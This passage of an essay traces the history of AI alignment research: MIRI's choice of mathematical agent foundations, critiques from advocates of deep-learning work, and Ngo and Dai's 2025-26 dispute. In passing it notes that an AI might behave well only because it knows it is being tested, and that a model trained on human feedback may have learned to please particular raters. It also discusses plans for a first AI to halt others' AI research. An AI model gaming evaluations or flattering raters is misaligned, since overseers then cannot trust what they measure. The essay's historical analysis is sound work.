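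This is again the agnostic version of the paradigm explanation, plus a reason not among the five: mathematics lets people study one difficulty at a time. It also makes the maximizer explanation harder to apply. If MIRI's researchers knew that their formal setting was unrealistic, they did not necessarily intend its idealized agents as a forecast. Yudkowsky could still have had a mistaken forecast in mind when he decided which obstacles were deep.

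Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the ground-up explanation when they recall their doubts about gradient descent in 2015. Former staff are less sure how far MIRI meant to build an AI itself. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. In the discussion of that piece, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered conversations at MIRI about what a first safe AI could do to prevent a catastrophe, such as melting all the GPUs, the chips used for training AI. When Taylor suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, the reply was that it had to be something much bigger. But Taylor found it unclear how much of this MIRI hoped to do itself and how much it was urging others to do.

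Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another former researcher, moved to the Bay Area in 2015 believing that nobody could stop AI research from accelerating. He thought theorists should therefore prepare the concepts that would let a field on the verge of general AI build a minimal version and use it to shut down AI research. He now says this idea had many important flaws and he doesn't know why he believed it. Few people from MIRI's circle have been as ready to call their original reasoning a mistake, but he describes a mistake of strategy and does not blame the mathematics.

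None of these people says that MIRI chose mathematics because it feared speeding up AI. Sabien mentions that fear, but gives it as the reason for MIRI's later decision to keep research private by default.

### Should deep learning have changed the argument?

In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares are persistently unable to revise their views. The AI systems in Yudkowsky's early essays were hand-coded, while today's learn from human writing, yet Yudkowsky and Soares have reached the same conclusions. Collier suspects that the change matters because human writing is full of human values, which is much the same reason Pope gives.

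Sabien replied to this complaint in the fundraiser comments. He said that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky, who had offered only casual guesses about methods. The important point, he said, was that any AI powerful enough to end wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, even if its designers understood every part of it. Sabien thought deep learning made the problem worse because people grow these systems without understanding them.

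If Sabien is right, MIRI's conclusions did not change with the rise of deep learning because they had never depended on a particular AI method. But his evidence is his memory of his colleague Yudkowsky's attitude over many years, and he says he cannot speak for Yudkowsky with authority. A forum critic remembered differently, writing that Yudkowsky still preferred symbolic AI in 2015 or 2016. In January 2026 the critic found the old Facebook comments and admitted to having misremembered important details.

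Another commenter had already cited a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky criticized neural networks and wrote that traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He therefore seems to have expected little of either approach, which is compatible with not knowing what would work but is more opinionated than the casual shrug Sabien remembers.

### What MIRI has reason to tell donors

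MIRI depends on donations, and it describes its history most simply when asking for them. In its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) wrote that its main focus "from 2000 to ~2022" had been technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. That fits the ground-up explanation, but it leaves out the early attempt to speed up AI and the years of community building, so several changes of mind look like one long effort. MIRI openly describes both periods in Bourgon's update and on its website. A reader of the June 2024 newsletter suggested that MIRI's campaigning would be more credible if it put more emphasis on having started out trying to speed up AI.

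The claim that research was too slow also suits the new strategy. If nobody can solve alignment in time, halting AI is the obvious thing to fund. If MIRI said that it had done the wrong kind of research, donors might prefer to support someone doing the right kind, or might question its leaders' judgment. In December 2024 MIRI said it did not know how many of the donors who funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund policy and communications. It added that the case for the new strategy was much simpler and less technical. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, recalls asking MIRI, while deciding on AI grants, why he should fund it over newer groups with more impressive staff and supporters. MIRI answered "moral clarity", which does not depend on how the research turned out.

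Still, there is good reason to think the pessimism is sincere. Soares announced in December 2020 that the main programme had largely failed, when MIRI had no new plan to replace it. An organization looking for a better pitch would be unlikely to start that way. MIRI also had no urgent need for money. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had allowed it to go without fundraisers, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve. The new message has also raised less than MIRI hoped. It reported that its 2025 fundraiser received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money, against a goal of $6 million.

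MIRI tells donors less about how it judges its past projects. One commenter on the fundraiser asked which had succeeded, which were justifiable failures, and how the institute had divided its money among them. In reply, Sabien gave the verdicts on agent foundations and the later push, but said he could not offer analogies to help outsiders evaluate future work, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. The budget is also hard to use for this purpose. MIRI set aside $2.3 million for research in 2026, but that figure includes most of its governance work, and it describes its remaining in-house alignment research as a small amount. Readers of the June 2024 newsletter had asked for postmortems on agent foundations and on the 2013 decision. The December 2024 update and the 2025 appeal contain neither.

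The closest thing to a postmortem comes from a researcher MIRI used to pay, writing in a forum discussion. The researcher considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious work on alignment, and thinks MIRI made important progress but missed the chance to do much more. In the researcher's view, MIRI was badly organized and gave too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, partly because it habitually distrusted ideas it had not invented. MIRI's official statements do not suggest, as this account does, that it did the right kind of research poorly. The researcher added that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this sort was doomed. The researcher also said that MIRI had never pressured them to keep quiet, but that they had still felt uncomfortable criticizing the people who wrote the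 paychecks.

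## How advocates of work on deep learning explain the slow turn towards it

Supporters of prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with roughly today's methods, complain less about the quality of MIRI's mathematics than about how few of the people who worried about advanced AI in the same years were studying neural networks, the systems that companies went on to build. In 2016, four years after the breakthrough in deep learning, Paul Christiano was among the first to argue for studying them. Some of these supporters say that until recently there was nothing suitable to experiment on. Others blame a taste for mathematics, the distance between alignment researchers and the rest of machine learning, or doubts that neural networks would keep improving as they got larger.

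### An excuse that expired

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic give the plainest statement of the access explanation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They define an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and observe that few researchers had pursued this goal directly. Most alignment research, they write, dealt with very specialized systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was "rather speculative and theoretical". In their view, anyone who can attack a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. They argue that researchers used to have one, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation", but that it no longer applied once large language models were available.

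Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2013 for waiting for better tools, so the idea was not new in 2021.

Generality matters because it gives a system more ways to fail. A program that plays Go can lose, but it can't give dangerous advice or falsely claim to have booked a flight, as an assistant that accepts any text can. People can also probe such an assistant with any question, including ones its designers never thought of.

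The paper's experiments support the access explanation better than its introduction does. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, totaling about 4,600 words, and placed them before each user's question. This alone made the models behave noticeably better. They often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the sample conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. The team tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The small ones became worse at other tasks, such as writing code, presumably because the long text interfered, while the large ones did almost as well as before. A researcher who had only small models would have concluded that making a model behave better makes it less capable, which is not true of the models people now use.

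Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, makes the point more generally in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He argues that increases in scale have repeatedly changed what AI systems are like, not just how well they perform. One of his examples is machine learning itself, which people had discussed since the 1950s but which became the dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s.

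### Experiments that did not need an assistant

This explanation covers less than it seems to, because if earlier alignment research included work on specialized systems and single techniques, some people were already running experiments. Askell and colleagues themselves build on a method that researchers developed without a general assistant. They published it in 2017 and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person looks at two examples of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A separate network learns from many such choices to predict which behavior the person would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system. In 2020 other researchers used the method to improve the summaries that language models write, and it later became a standard way to train assistants.

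The lack of capable general AI therefore explains why nobody tested general assistants in 2013, but not why MIRI proved theorems that year instead of doing something like the Atari work.

On AXRP in December 2021, Christiano said that the largest training runs then cost at least about $10 million, but that they had been extremely small five years earlier and had used much less than the power of a single GPU ten years earlier. AI systems in 2011 were therefore weak, but they were accessible to anyone who wanted to start such experiments then, since a good desktop computer could have matched a typical training run. Access became a serious problem only later, when the best models belonged to a few companies.

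Even now, access to the largest models matters only for some safety research. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, interviewed Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and former student at CHAI, the Berkeley research center. Shah said that such access really helps if the plan is to have AI systems criticize one another's answers, since more capable models make better critics. But people can use small models for useful work on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, and on red teaming, the search for inputs that make a system behave badly. By that standard, a safety researcher could have started on interpretability in 2013 with an image classifier, as some machine learning researchers did for other reasons.

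In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for a more practical approach to AI safety. They are severe critics of theory, but they find it very difficult to imagine that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have developed a technique that would still work in 2022. They describe machine learning as a field in which new methods arrive like tsunamis and wipe out most of what came before. Almost nothing from language processing before 2018 is still relevant, they say, and almost nothing from computer vision before 2012.

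Hendrycks and Woodside say such a person could have created datasets and recruited people. If more researchers had been working on safety in 2009, there would have been many more professors to supervise students by 2022. This criticism faults the early theorists for failing to build a community inside machine learning, whereas the usual one faults them for failing to run experiments. MIRI's community building before 2013 had centered on other subjects.

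Shah's career suggests how few places there were to study AI safety. He began a doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year, after he became convinced that aligned AI was important. He told Wiblin that CHAI used to be basically the only place where one could do a doctorate on safety. A student without a supervisor also lacks access to the field, though better AI systems do not directly solve that problem.

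### The example of computer vision

Hendrycks and Woodside's main historical argument is an analogy with computer vision, the attempt to get machines to recognize what is in an image. The field began in the 1960s, and in the 1970s researchers studied how a scene produces an image. In the 1980s they treated vision as applied mathematics, with tools from geometry, probability, control theory and optimization. By the end of the 1990s they had largely worked out the geometry, and methods that learn from data were coming back. Recognition improved greatly in the 2000s. In the 2010s huge collections of images and much more computing power allowed deep learning to become the dominant method.

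Hendrycks and Woodside write that many extremely able people had worked on the mathematics, but it did not solve vision because vision is not the kind of problem that mathematics solves. They compare the mistake to starting work on a mail delivery robot by studying differential geometry.

Benchmarks were much of what replaced the mathematics. With ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, researchers could test a new idea by training a network, counting how many photographs it labeled correctly and comparing the score with other people's. This made small improvements visible, so they accumulated even when nobody could explain them. One of the most important was the residual connection, which adds a layer's input x to its output f(x), so that the next layer receives f(x) + x. Hendrycks and Woodside use it as an example of an improvement that researchers still struggled to explain in hindsight.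 In *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner includes it in a short list of hacks that he counts among deep learning's biggest breakthroughs, and he expects progress in alignment to look similar.

The analogy is weakest where it relies on measurement. If a vision program mislabels a cat, anyone can see the mistake. There is no such test for an AI that is more capable than the people checking it, and a system that understood it was being tested might behave well for that reason alone. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post argued that safety is also different because a researcher has to find every way a system could go wrong, while improving performance takes only one change that works. The commenter wanted more "galaxy brained proofs" but admitted there was a good chance they were reasoning backwards from an existing belief.

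A reader of Hendrycks and Woodside's post disputed its history. The reader wrote that theory shaped machine learning systems for decades, and that learning displaced it by performing better. The reader argued that this is little reason to prefer learning if safety matters more than performance, and that people might have to accept less capable systems to get ones they can reason about. The reader added that theorists had predicted several kinds of failure before anyone saw them in real systems.

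By Hendrycks and Woodside's own account, deep learning succeeded with the help of data and computing power that nobody had in 1985, so a vision researcher who chose geometry then may have chosen well. Early writers on AI risk could make the same argument about the 2000s, but it is harder to make about 2013, when neural networks had already transformed computer vision.

### Problems first or concepts first

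Christiano's criticism of agent foundations is mostly about the order of work. If aligning AI will one day require a theory of bounded rationality, which would describe how to reason well with limited time and computing power, a researcher could try to develop it now. Christiano told AXRP that he would rather work on a concrete alignment problem until he got stuck without the theory, because he would then know what he needed from it. He doubts that a complete theory of such a subject exists. There are many partial answers, and it's hard to choose among them without a specific problem to solve.

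In his own research he starts with something a dangerous AI might learn, asks how a safe one could learn something equally useful, and then tries to write down an algorithm. If a question about the nature of optimization comes up, he reads what others have written about it and goes back to the algorithm. He called the opposite approach "not totally crazy" and said it might suit sciences that begin by observing nature. He also acknowledged that the disagreement might really come from different beliefs about AI.

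He was harsher about theory in general on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023. He said that most theoretical computer science has very little chance of affecting practice, and that anyone who thinks about it can usually tell beforehand. He argued that theorists seldom work on the problems that matter to practitioners because those are rarely the ones they can easily make progress on. This criticism applies at least partly to MIRI's choice of tiling, which it made because researchers could state the problem precisely.

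However, Christiano's account of his own success can be read as a partial defence of the theorists. He helped to develop training on human preferences, and the podcast's host asked how he had found a theoretical idea that millions of people now depend on. He answered that the idea was very simple and that somebody would have had it anyway, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". If so, alignment researchers who ignored neural networks delayed such methods by a few years at most. One could even argue that a small group should leave the obvious steps to others and do work that would not happen otherwise.

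Christiano gives roughly this reason for his later research, which is also theoretical. In 2023 he and three colleagues were looking for a formal standard for explanations of a neural network's behavior, something like a mathematical proof with looser rules. He called it a good bet, but thought that more people should be doing ordinary interpretability. Aschenbrenner, who also advocates work on deep learning, disagrees with Christiano about theory almost as much as either of them disagrees with MIRI. He dismissed the project as "galaxy-brained math proofs". He accepts that alignment needs more conceptual work than ordinary AI research does, but thinks this work should be used to design experiments that resemble the eventual problem, which researchers should then carry out.

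Others have blamed habit more directly. In the 2021 comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one participant argued that MIRI had kept to its approach through all the big advances in deep learning, and that this suggested it was too attached to a particular framing. The same person complained of repeatedly having to reassure anxious newcomers that they did not need to master decision theory. Another commenter questioned this reading of MIRI's persistence, which rests on an inference. MIRI might have persisted because it had considered deep learning and found no reason to change its mind.

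Skills may have mattered as much as opinions. In one forum exchange, somebody who had worked on the mathematics of decision theory told a machine learning researcher that his new idea was the most hopeful thing they had seen in years, but that its mathematics felt "stubbornly alien", so they could not jump in and help. Someone in that position already sees the promise of the work but might need several years of retraining to contribute to it.

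### Two groups that ignored each other

Steinhardt, who entered machine learning in 2011, thinks both sides were at fault. In *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts he began in January 2022, he distinguishes an "Engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a "Philosophy" approach, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. Engineers and philosophers sometimes agree on a conclusion, such as that AI systems with the wrong objectives are an important problem, but engineers believe this because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system and philosophers because of arguments like Bostrom's. They disagree about most of what follows. Engineers tend to think the philosophers are confused, and philosophers tend to think most engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety.

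Steinhardt came from the engineering side and has since moved towards the middle. He reports that the typical machine learning researcher has about 0% sympathy for the philosophical side. His *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) argues that people predicting the behavior of future AI usually reason from current systems or from humans, and that they should use thought experiments as well. If scale keeps producing surprises, some dangerous failures may not exist in any current system and may appear too quickly for anyone to wait for them. But he thinks well-chosen empirical experiments reveal a surprising amount about later systems, and that philosophers still underrate them. When a reader asked for evidence that philosophy predicts better, he replied that it doesn't, and suggested giving each approach about half the weight.

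Shah explained the engineers' attitude to Wiblin and Harris by saying that machine learning is "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments" because researchers have produced a lot of theory about neural networks that does not predict experiments very well. He largely shares the attitude. Most conceptual arguments about alignment move him only slightly, since he expects counterarguments he hasn't thought of.

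This kind of distance between theorists and machine learning researchers can slow a field down even if everyone in it is reasonable. The researchers had the skills to study the theorists' worry, but few took it seriously. Christiano said on AXRP that as more people joined the discussion, opinion about AI risk became more ordinary and shifted towards expecting gradual progress and very large projects. He likes to think this was partly because the newcomers noticed hidden assumptions. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say they preferred a comfortable story.

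Alignment researchers were still a small minority in 2023. Aschenbrenner estimated that year that there were about 300 of them in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. At OpenAI, a company of about 400, a team of about seven worked on aligning superhuman systems. His essay is mainly a complaint about 2023 and offers little history, but he says that alignment was becoming a science with real experiments, unlike five years earlier, which is a version of the access explanation. The experience of Shah's colleagues suggests that access and distance are connected. Some had come to DeepMind to do interesting machine learning and had thought little about general AI. They became more willing to listen to arguments about risk after they saw what the new models could do.

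### Doubts about scale

Researchers may also have been slow to turn to deep learning because they did not expect neural networks to advance very far. In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk he gave as a doctoral student, Shah listed several open disagreements in the field. One was whether current methods plus more computing power would be enough for powerful AI, or whether it would take deep new insights. He pointed out that many research agendas make sense only if one side or the other is right.

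Christiano's forecasts do not fit neatly with this explanation of who turned to deep learning and who didn't. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2011 he expected no "insane AI" for ten years, and after that a chance of about 1% a year. In 2016, when he was urging people to work on existing methods, he still expected nothing of the kind for five years, followed by 1% or 2% a year. The 2016 forecast implies at most about a one-in-six chance by 2030. He favored early work on neural networks because it would be useful if dangerous AI was eventually built from them, even if that was unlikely to happen soon.

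A theorist with the same forecast could have drawn the opposite conclusion, that there was time to get the foundations right. Expectations about dates therefore explain the slow turn to deep learning less well than expectations about methods do.

### Theory for a different kind of AI

Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "really, really skeptical" that abstract work on decision theory would solve alignment, which he regards as a machine learning problem. One reader replied that this might give a false impression, because the earlier research had aimed at "developing new, alignable algorithms", not at aligning existing deep learning. Someone who didn't know that might think the theorists had expected decision theory to fix neural networks.

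The reader supported this with a 2019 talk in which Christiano contrasted two ways to build AI. Developers could build systems whose beliefs and reasoning they understand, or they could optimize a black box until it performs well. Someone who thinks the first kind is easier to align can help by advancing it, so that developers give up less by choosing safe AI. Christiano said this was MIRI's view and was not especially rare among academics.

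Shah had given a similar account in his talk. He said that powerful AI will be a powerful optimizer, and that strong selection leads to extremes. For example, the average American man is about five feet ten, but very few professional basketball players are that short. Everyday reasoning about typical cases may therefore fail for powerful AI. According to Shah, this reasoning led researchers at MIRI in particular to try to understand how intelligence works, so that people could design AI systems they understood.

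This is the ground-up explanation, and it is more credible because Christiano and Shah did not share MIRI's approach and were speaking before ChatGPT made that approach look outdated. However, neither account is from 2013, and both describe other people's reasons. If Christiano and Shah were right, the access explanation has little to do with MIRI, because a group trying to invent a new kind of AI would not have been waiting for a better neural network.

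It also changes what critics can fault the theorists for. The theorists may have misjudged their chances of replacing neural networks, but they did not misunderstand what decision theory could do for such systems. Hendrycks and Woodside answer that researchers with a problem to solve "don't get to choose their favorite paradigm" and have to work with the one that succeeds. That was easier to say in 2022 than in 2005, when no method had succeeded. The reader defended only "earlier forms" of the theorists' research. By 2023, anyone doing decision theory for this purpose had to believe that a new kind of AI could overtake the successors of GPT-4, or that a halt would give it time to catch up.

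## A dispute of 2025 and 2026: was theory the better start?

Richard Ngo thinks alignment research went wrong when it turned to machine learning. In 2026 he began a series of posts on the field's history, and in the first he called the early rationalist community, the online writers and readers around Yudkowsky, "a beacon of intellectual clarity". He praised its conceptual work, including some of MIRI's theorems, and argued that science advances by developing new concepts. He wants an explanation from the people who took up neural networks in the name of safety, whereas most critics want one from the theorists who neglected them.

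Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, replied that the early period was not a model of clear thinking, because MIRI planned to build a world-changing AI itself with a small team. Ngo and Dai are arguing about how good the early approach was, but they have also brought up evidence of what MIRI was trying to do, which is relevant to the ground-up and caution explanations.

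### From human feedback to ChatGPT

According to *What just happened?*, the second post in the series, alignment researchers aimed to advance alignment faster than capabilities (the power of AI systems). Ngo thinks this goal left so much room for rationalization that only criticism from colleagues could have kept researchers honest, and there was hardly any. Researchers were afraid to criticize powerful people in public and inclined to assume good faith.

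Ngo thinks the trouble started with a reasonable idea. He accepts that Christiano's 2016 forecast about prosaic AI has proved right, since AI has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamental discovery about what intelligence is. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) credits that forecast with shaping the field's standard way of thinking. Ngo objects to the work that followed. Christiano and others had proposed methods of scalable oversight, ways people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Christiano's own proposal was to combine many systems that imitate people into a more capable whole, on the theory that imitation is safe. But the engineers in the group then trained language models on human ratings, and added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. Ngo sees very little in the resulting papers that would have been different if the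 researchers had wanted only more powerful AI.

One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who was working on it in 2021, presented it as an alignment project because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

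Christiano has argued that human feedback was not very important to ChatGPT, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo answers with a result from InstructGPT, another of ChatGPT's forerunners. OpenAI's raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. The researcher Beth Barnes objected that the smaller model had probably learned to please those raters in particular. Ngo finds this plausible but doesn't think it changes much. Her objection does suggest that the comparison is a poor measure of general ability, but pleasing the user is a large part of a chatbot's appeal.

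### Building something to study

Ngo's account of how language models grew reverses the access explanation. In his account, safety researchers lacked models capable enough to study, so they built them. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. His colleague Geoffrey Irving recalled that they had struggled to get models to follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Irving moved to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to GPT-2, and in 2020 helped start its first large language model, Gopher.

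Askell and colleagues argued in Anthropic's first paper that the excuse had expired. Ngo replies that they were inventing an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making existing assistants safer.

Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo instead blames Christiano for joining OpenAI and not criticizing it publicly while he worked there, because his good reputation helped to justify projects he disagreed with. After readers pointed him to further evidence, Ngo also withdrew one charge against Amodei, that he was unwilling to hold back a paper showing how predictably models improve with scale.

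### Overhangs

Some researchers defended faster progress as a safety measure. They worried about overhangs, which are unused resources that somebody could suddenly apply to AI. For example, if models stay small while the supply of chips grows, a company might one day scale up a hundredfold and leave nobody time to react. Using these resources early would make later progress slower and safer. Christiano thought it significantly better for transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a world already spending that much has less room for a sudden jump.

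The overhang argument only works if something else holds progress back later. Ngo says that people tended to assume such a limit without asking whether their colleagues were removing it. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. When Ngo heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase computing power, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Ngo concedes that nobody can strictly refute the overhang argument, because one can always imagine a history that went worse.

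### Ngo's own part

Ngo took part in much of this. He joined DeepMind in 2018, and the following year he worked with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic on training characters in game-like worlds to follow written instructions. He also designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, according to AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He has since written that he was wrong to push the field towards the concepts of machine learning.

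He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the series, he found that he had once downvoted a forum post about the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He doesn't claim much credit for leaving the company, which he did mainly because a team there was dissolving and he would have had much less freedom in his research.

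Admissions like these make him a more believable witness to what went on inside the companies, but not to the 2000s or 2013, which he did not see from the inside. His praise for the early period is therefore a reader's judgment of its work.

### Was the theory any safer?

Ngo admires some experimental work, including the early research of Anthropic's interpretability team and studies of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training examples. He distinguishes between trying to understand something and asking only whether a method will work soon. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that this distinction would be bad for science, because it restricts the questions people may ask and leads them to overlook simple approaches. Ngo answered that he wanted no such restrictions.

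He is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both missed this possibility because they implicitly assumed that a deeper understanding of intelligence would mainly help with building an aligned AI from scratch. If he is right about MIRI, that supports the ground-up explanation.

One reader pointed out a tension in Ngo's argument. If new concepts drive scientific progress, good theory should speed up AI as well. Another reader gave the example of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical work on defining intelligence arguably helped people see what general AI would be. Hutter devised AIXI, and Legg co-founded DeepMind. Ngo admitted that there was a deep gap here that he would have to bridge.

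Dai had raised the same worry in 2013, complaining that MIRI's mathematics might bring AI sooner. Someone replied that the work on self-reference seemed much more relevant to keeping an AI's goals stable than to making it intelligent. Still, at least one well-informed person at the time did not regard mathematics as the cautious choice. Ngo doubts that the comparison between alignment and capabilities guided MIRI much. In 2015 Soares described MIRI's research as a search for what people would still be unable to do if the problem were far simpler, and in 2018 Yudkowsky warned in a dialogue against drawing direct links from the research to its uses. Both count against the view that MIRI chose mathematics out of caution, though Ngo also credits MIRI for later keeping its results private.

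A research group in Prague is a clearer case of caution. One of its members told Ngo that at a retreat in early 2023 the group had discussed several obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. They published nothing about them and "went on working on theory of agents composed of other agents". The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money. Fear of speeding up AI can evidently keep researchers working on theory, but this case came ten years after MIRI's decision.

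Some readers also thought Ngo overrated the theory. One had come up with the main idea behind a result Ngo praises. In that result, two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that these proofs exist despite their apparent circularity, so both programs cooperate. The contributor loves this kind of work and calls agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now developing. Enjoyment seems to have been reason enough for this person, at least, to do the mathematics.

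Another reader suspected that intelligence is too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin. He counted expected utility maximization, like their theories, as a simple and powerful idea. Turner thinks it led researchers astray, whereas Ngo hopes agent foundations will produce another idea like it.

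### Wei Dai's case against the early strategy

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, published the year before Ngo's series, Dai argues that MIRI's plan of about 2013 would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He says MIRI would have relied on its own controversial philosophy about the nature of morality. A small team could also never have been confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so switching the AI on would have been reckless, but the plan would have been pointless if the team refused to do so. Success would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with.

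His last argument is that the plan encouraged rivals and made it harder for calls for a pause to get attention. He cites an account of DeepMind's origins in which Legg first encountered the idea of general AI at a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, then co-founded the company in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. This account is awkward for Ngo because it means people from the clear-sighted early period helped start the race years before anyone scaled up a language model.

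Steven Byrnes, who defended MIRI partly as devil's advocate, replied that Dai was confusing the decision to draw attention to AI with the decision to try to build it. Byrnes argued that Yudkowsky drew attention to AI by giving talks and introducing people, which he could have done without planning to build anything. Byrnes also doubted that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to succeed. He thought the case for MIRI's plan had always been that it was very bad but every alternative was worse. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and first raise human intelligence, for instance through embryo selection. Byrnes expected a world with more geniuses to reach dangerous AI sooner, with the safety problem no nearer to a solution.

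### Did MIRI mean to build the AI itself?

The evidence for 2013 is good, at least about Yudkowsky. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a forum thread from that year, he wrote that success was "defined most obviously as actually constructing an FAI", or Friendly AI. He would not have counted his life wasted if MIRI had closed and others had taken up its work, but he thought it would be very dangerous for the institute not to try to build one. He argued that someone who only means to lecture others is unlikely to confront the hardest problems. In a note to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai cites a 2013 passage, found by Taylor, according to which Yudkowsky generally spoke of Friendly AI as something that MIRI, or a group playing the same role, would create.

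This supports the ground-up explanation and dates from the right period. It also shows that Yudkowsky valued the intention to build partly because it forced researchers to face problems they might otherwise have avoided.

One of his colleagues, a MIRI research fellow, saw the task differently. He or she argued in the thread that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then a few hundred AIs not much more capable than humans, running 1,200 times as fast, could do it in less than a month. (Fifty years divided by 1,200 is about 15 days.) On this view, a small group of theorists did not have to finish the job before anyone built capable AI. Dai worried that such AIs would be better at improving AI than at the philosophy that safety required.

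In another 2013 thread, a commenter who seems to have been associated with MIRI told Dai that the institute's current strategy was to make progress in mathematics and interest academic mathematicians, which was different from having a small team build the AI. Dai said he had thought the mathematics was preparation for the small team, since it would widen the pool of recruits and give academics the safer problems. The commenter agreed that this was the intention, but added that the same work would let MIRI switch to a broad academic effort if the problem proved too hard for a few people. Someone could therefore support the mathematics without wanting MIRI to build the AI.

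The evidence for 2016 is weaker. In the comments on Ngo's first post, Dai wrote that if the funder Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money that year, it would have been paying for an attempt to build Friendly AI. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai pointed to the earlier statements and the lack of any clear retraction until much later. He also said that Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him some time after 2016 that the institute was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards general AI. He thinks she wanted him to speak out against it. Dai is recalling what she said years ago, and her own comments on his 2025 post are more guarded.

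Dai adds that by 2016 MIRI was giving up, or had largely given up, the idea of an AI that would run the future according to humanity's considered wishes. It was turning to a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task, such as stopping others from building dangerous AI. Another participant also remembers a switch around that time. But this change in the kind of AI to build is little evidence of who was meant to build it.

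Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, remembers things differently. He spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and says the plan was nearly always to make technical progress, create a field that could contribute, and help important decision-makers think more sanely. He reads MIRI's writing about limited AI as advice to whoever ended up building one. After discussing it with him and Taylor, Dai changed his description of the plan from an AI meant "to take over the world" to a "world-altering" one. Habryka allows that MIRI may have been more intent on building something during its secretive years, a period he understands much less well. Benson-Tilsen had the impression that the all-powerful AI was mostly a thought experiment for testing designs, since a design that would be disastrous in an AI that took over the world is probably also unsafe for a smaller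 but still difficult task.

Dai suspects that different people at MIRI had different plans, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to build an AI and the most influential. This would reconcile most of the memories. Ngo has not quite settled on a view. He says in the comments that Dai is probably overstating the case, but in his second post he cites Dai for the claim that MIRI was trying to build an AI itself.

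### A plan that could fail safely

Ngo's main answer to Dai, which does not depend on dates, is that MIRI's plan would at least fail gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations rather than to spend a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. If the researchers got stuck, they would have built nothing dangerous, and if they succeeded, they would understand agency far better and could reconsider what to do next.

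Dai takes less comfort from this. He thinks the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas for a safe AI fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Both views can be right, since a plan may be harmless if it fails early and very dangerous if it nearly succeeds. Benson-Tilsen replied to Dai that a team can try to solve the problem and build nothing if it fails, and that many MIRI researchers did move on to other things when alignment proved too difficult. But those researchers never had a theory that seemed to work, so nobody knows whether they would have resisted using one.

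### Compared with what?

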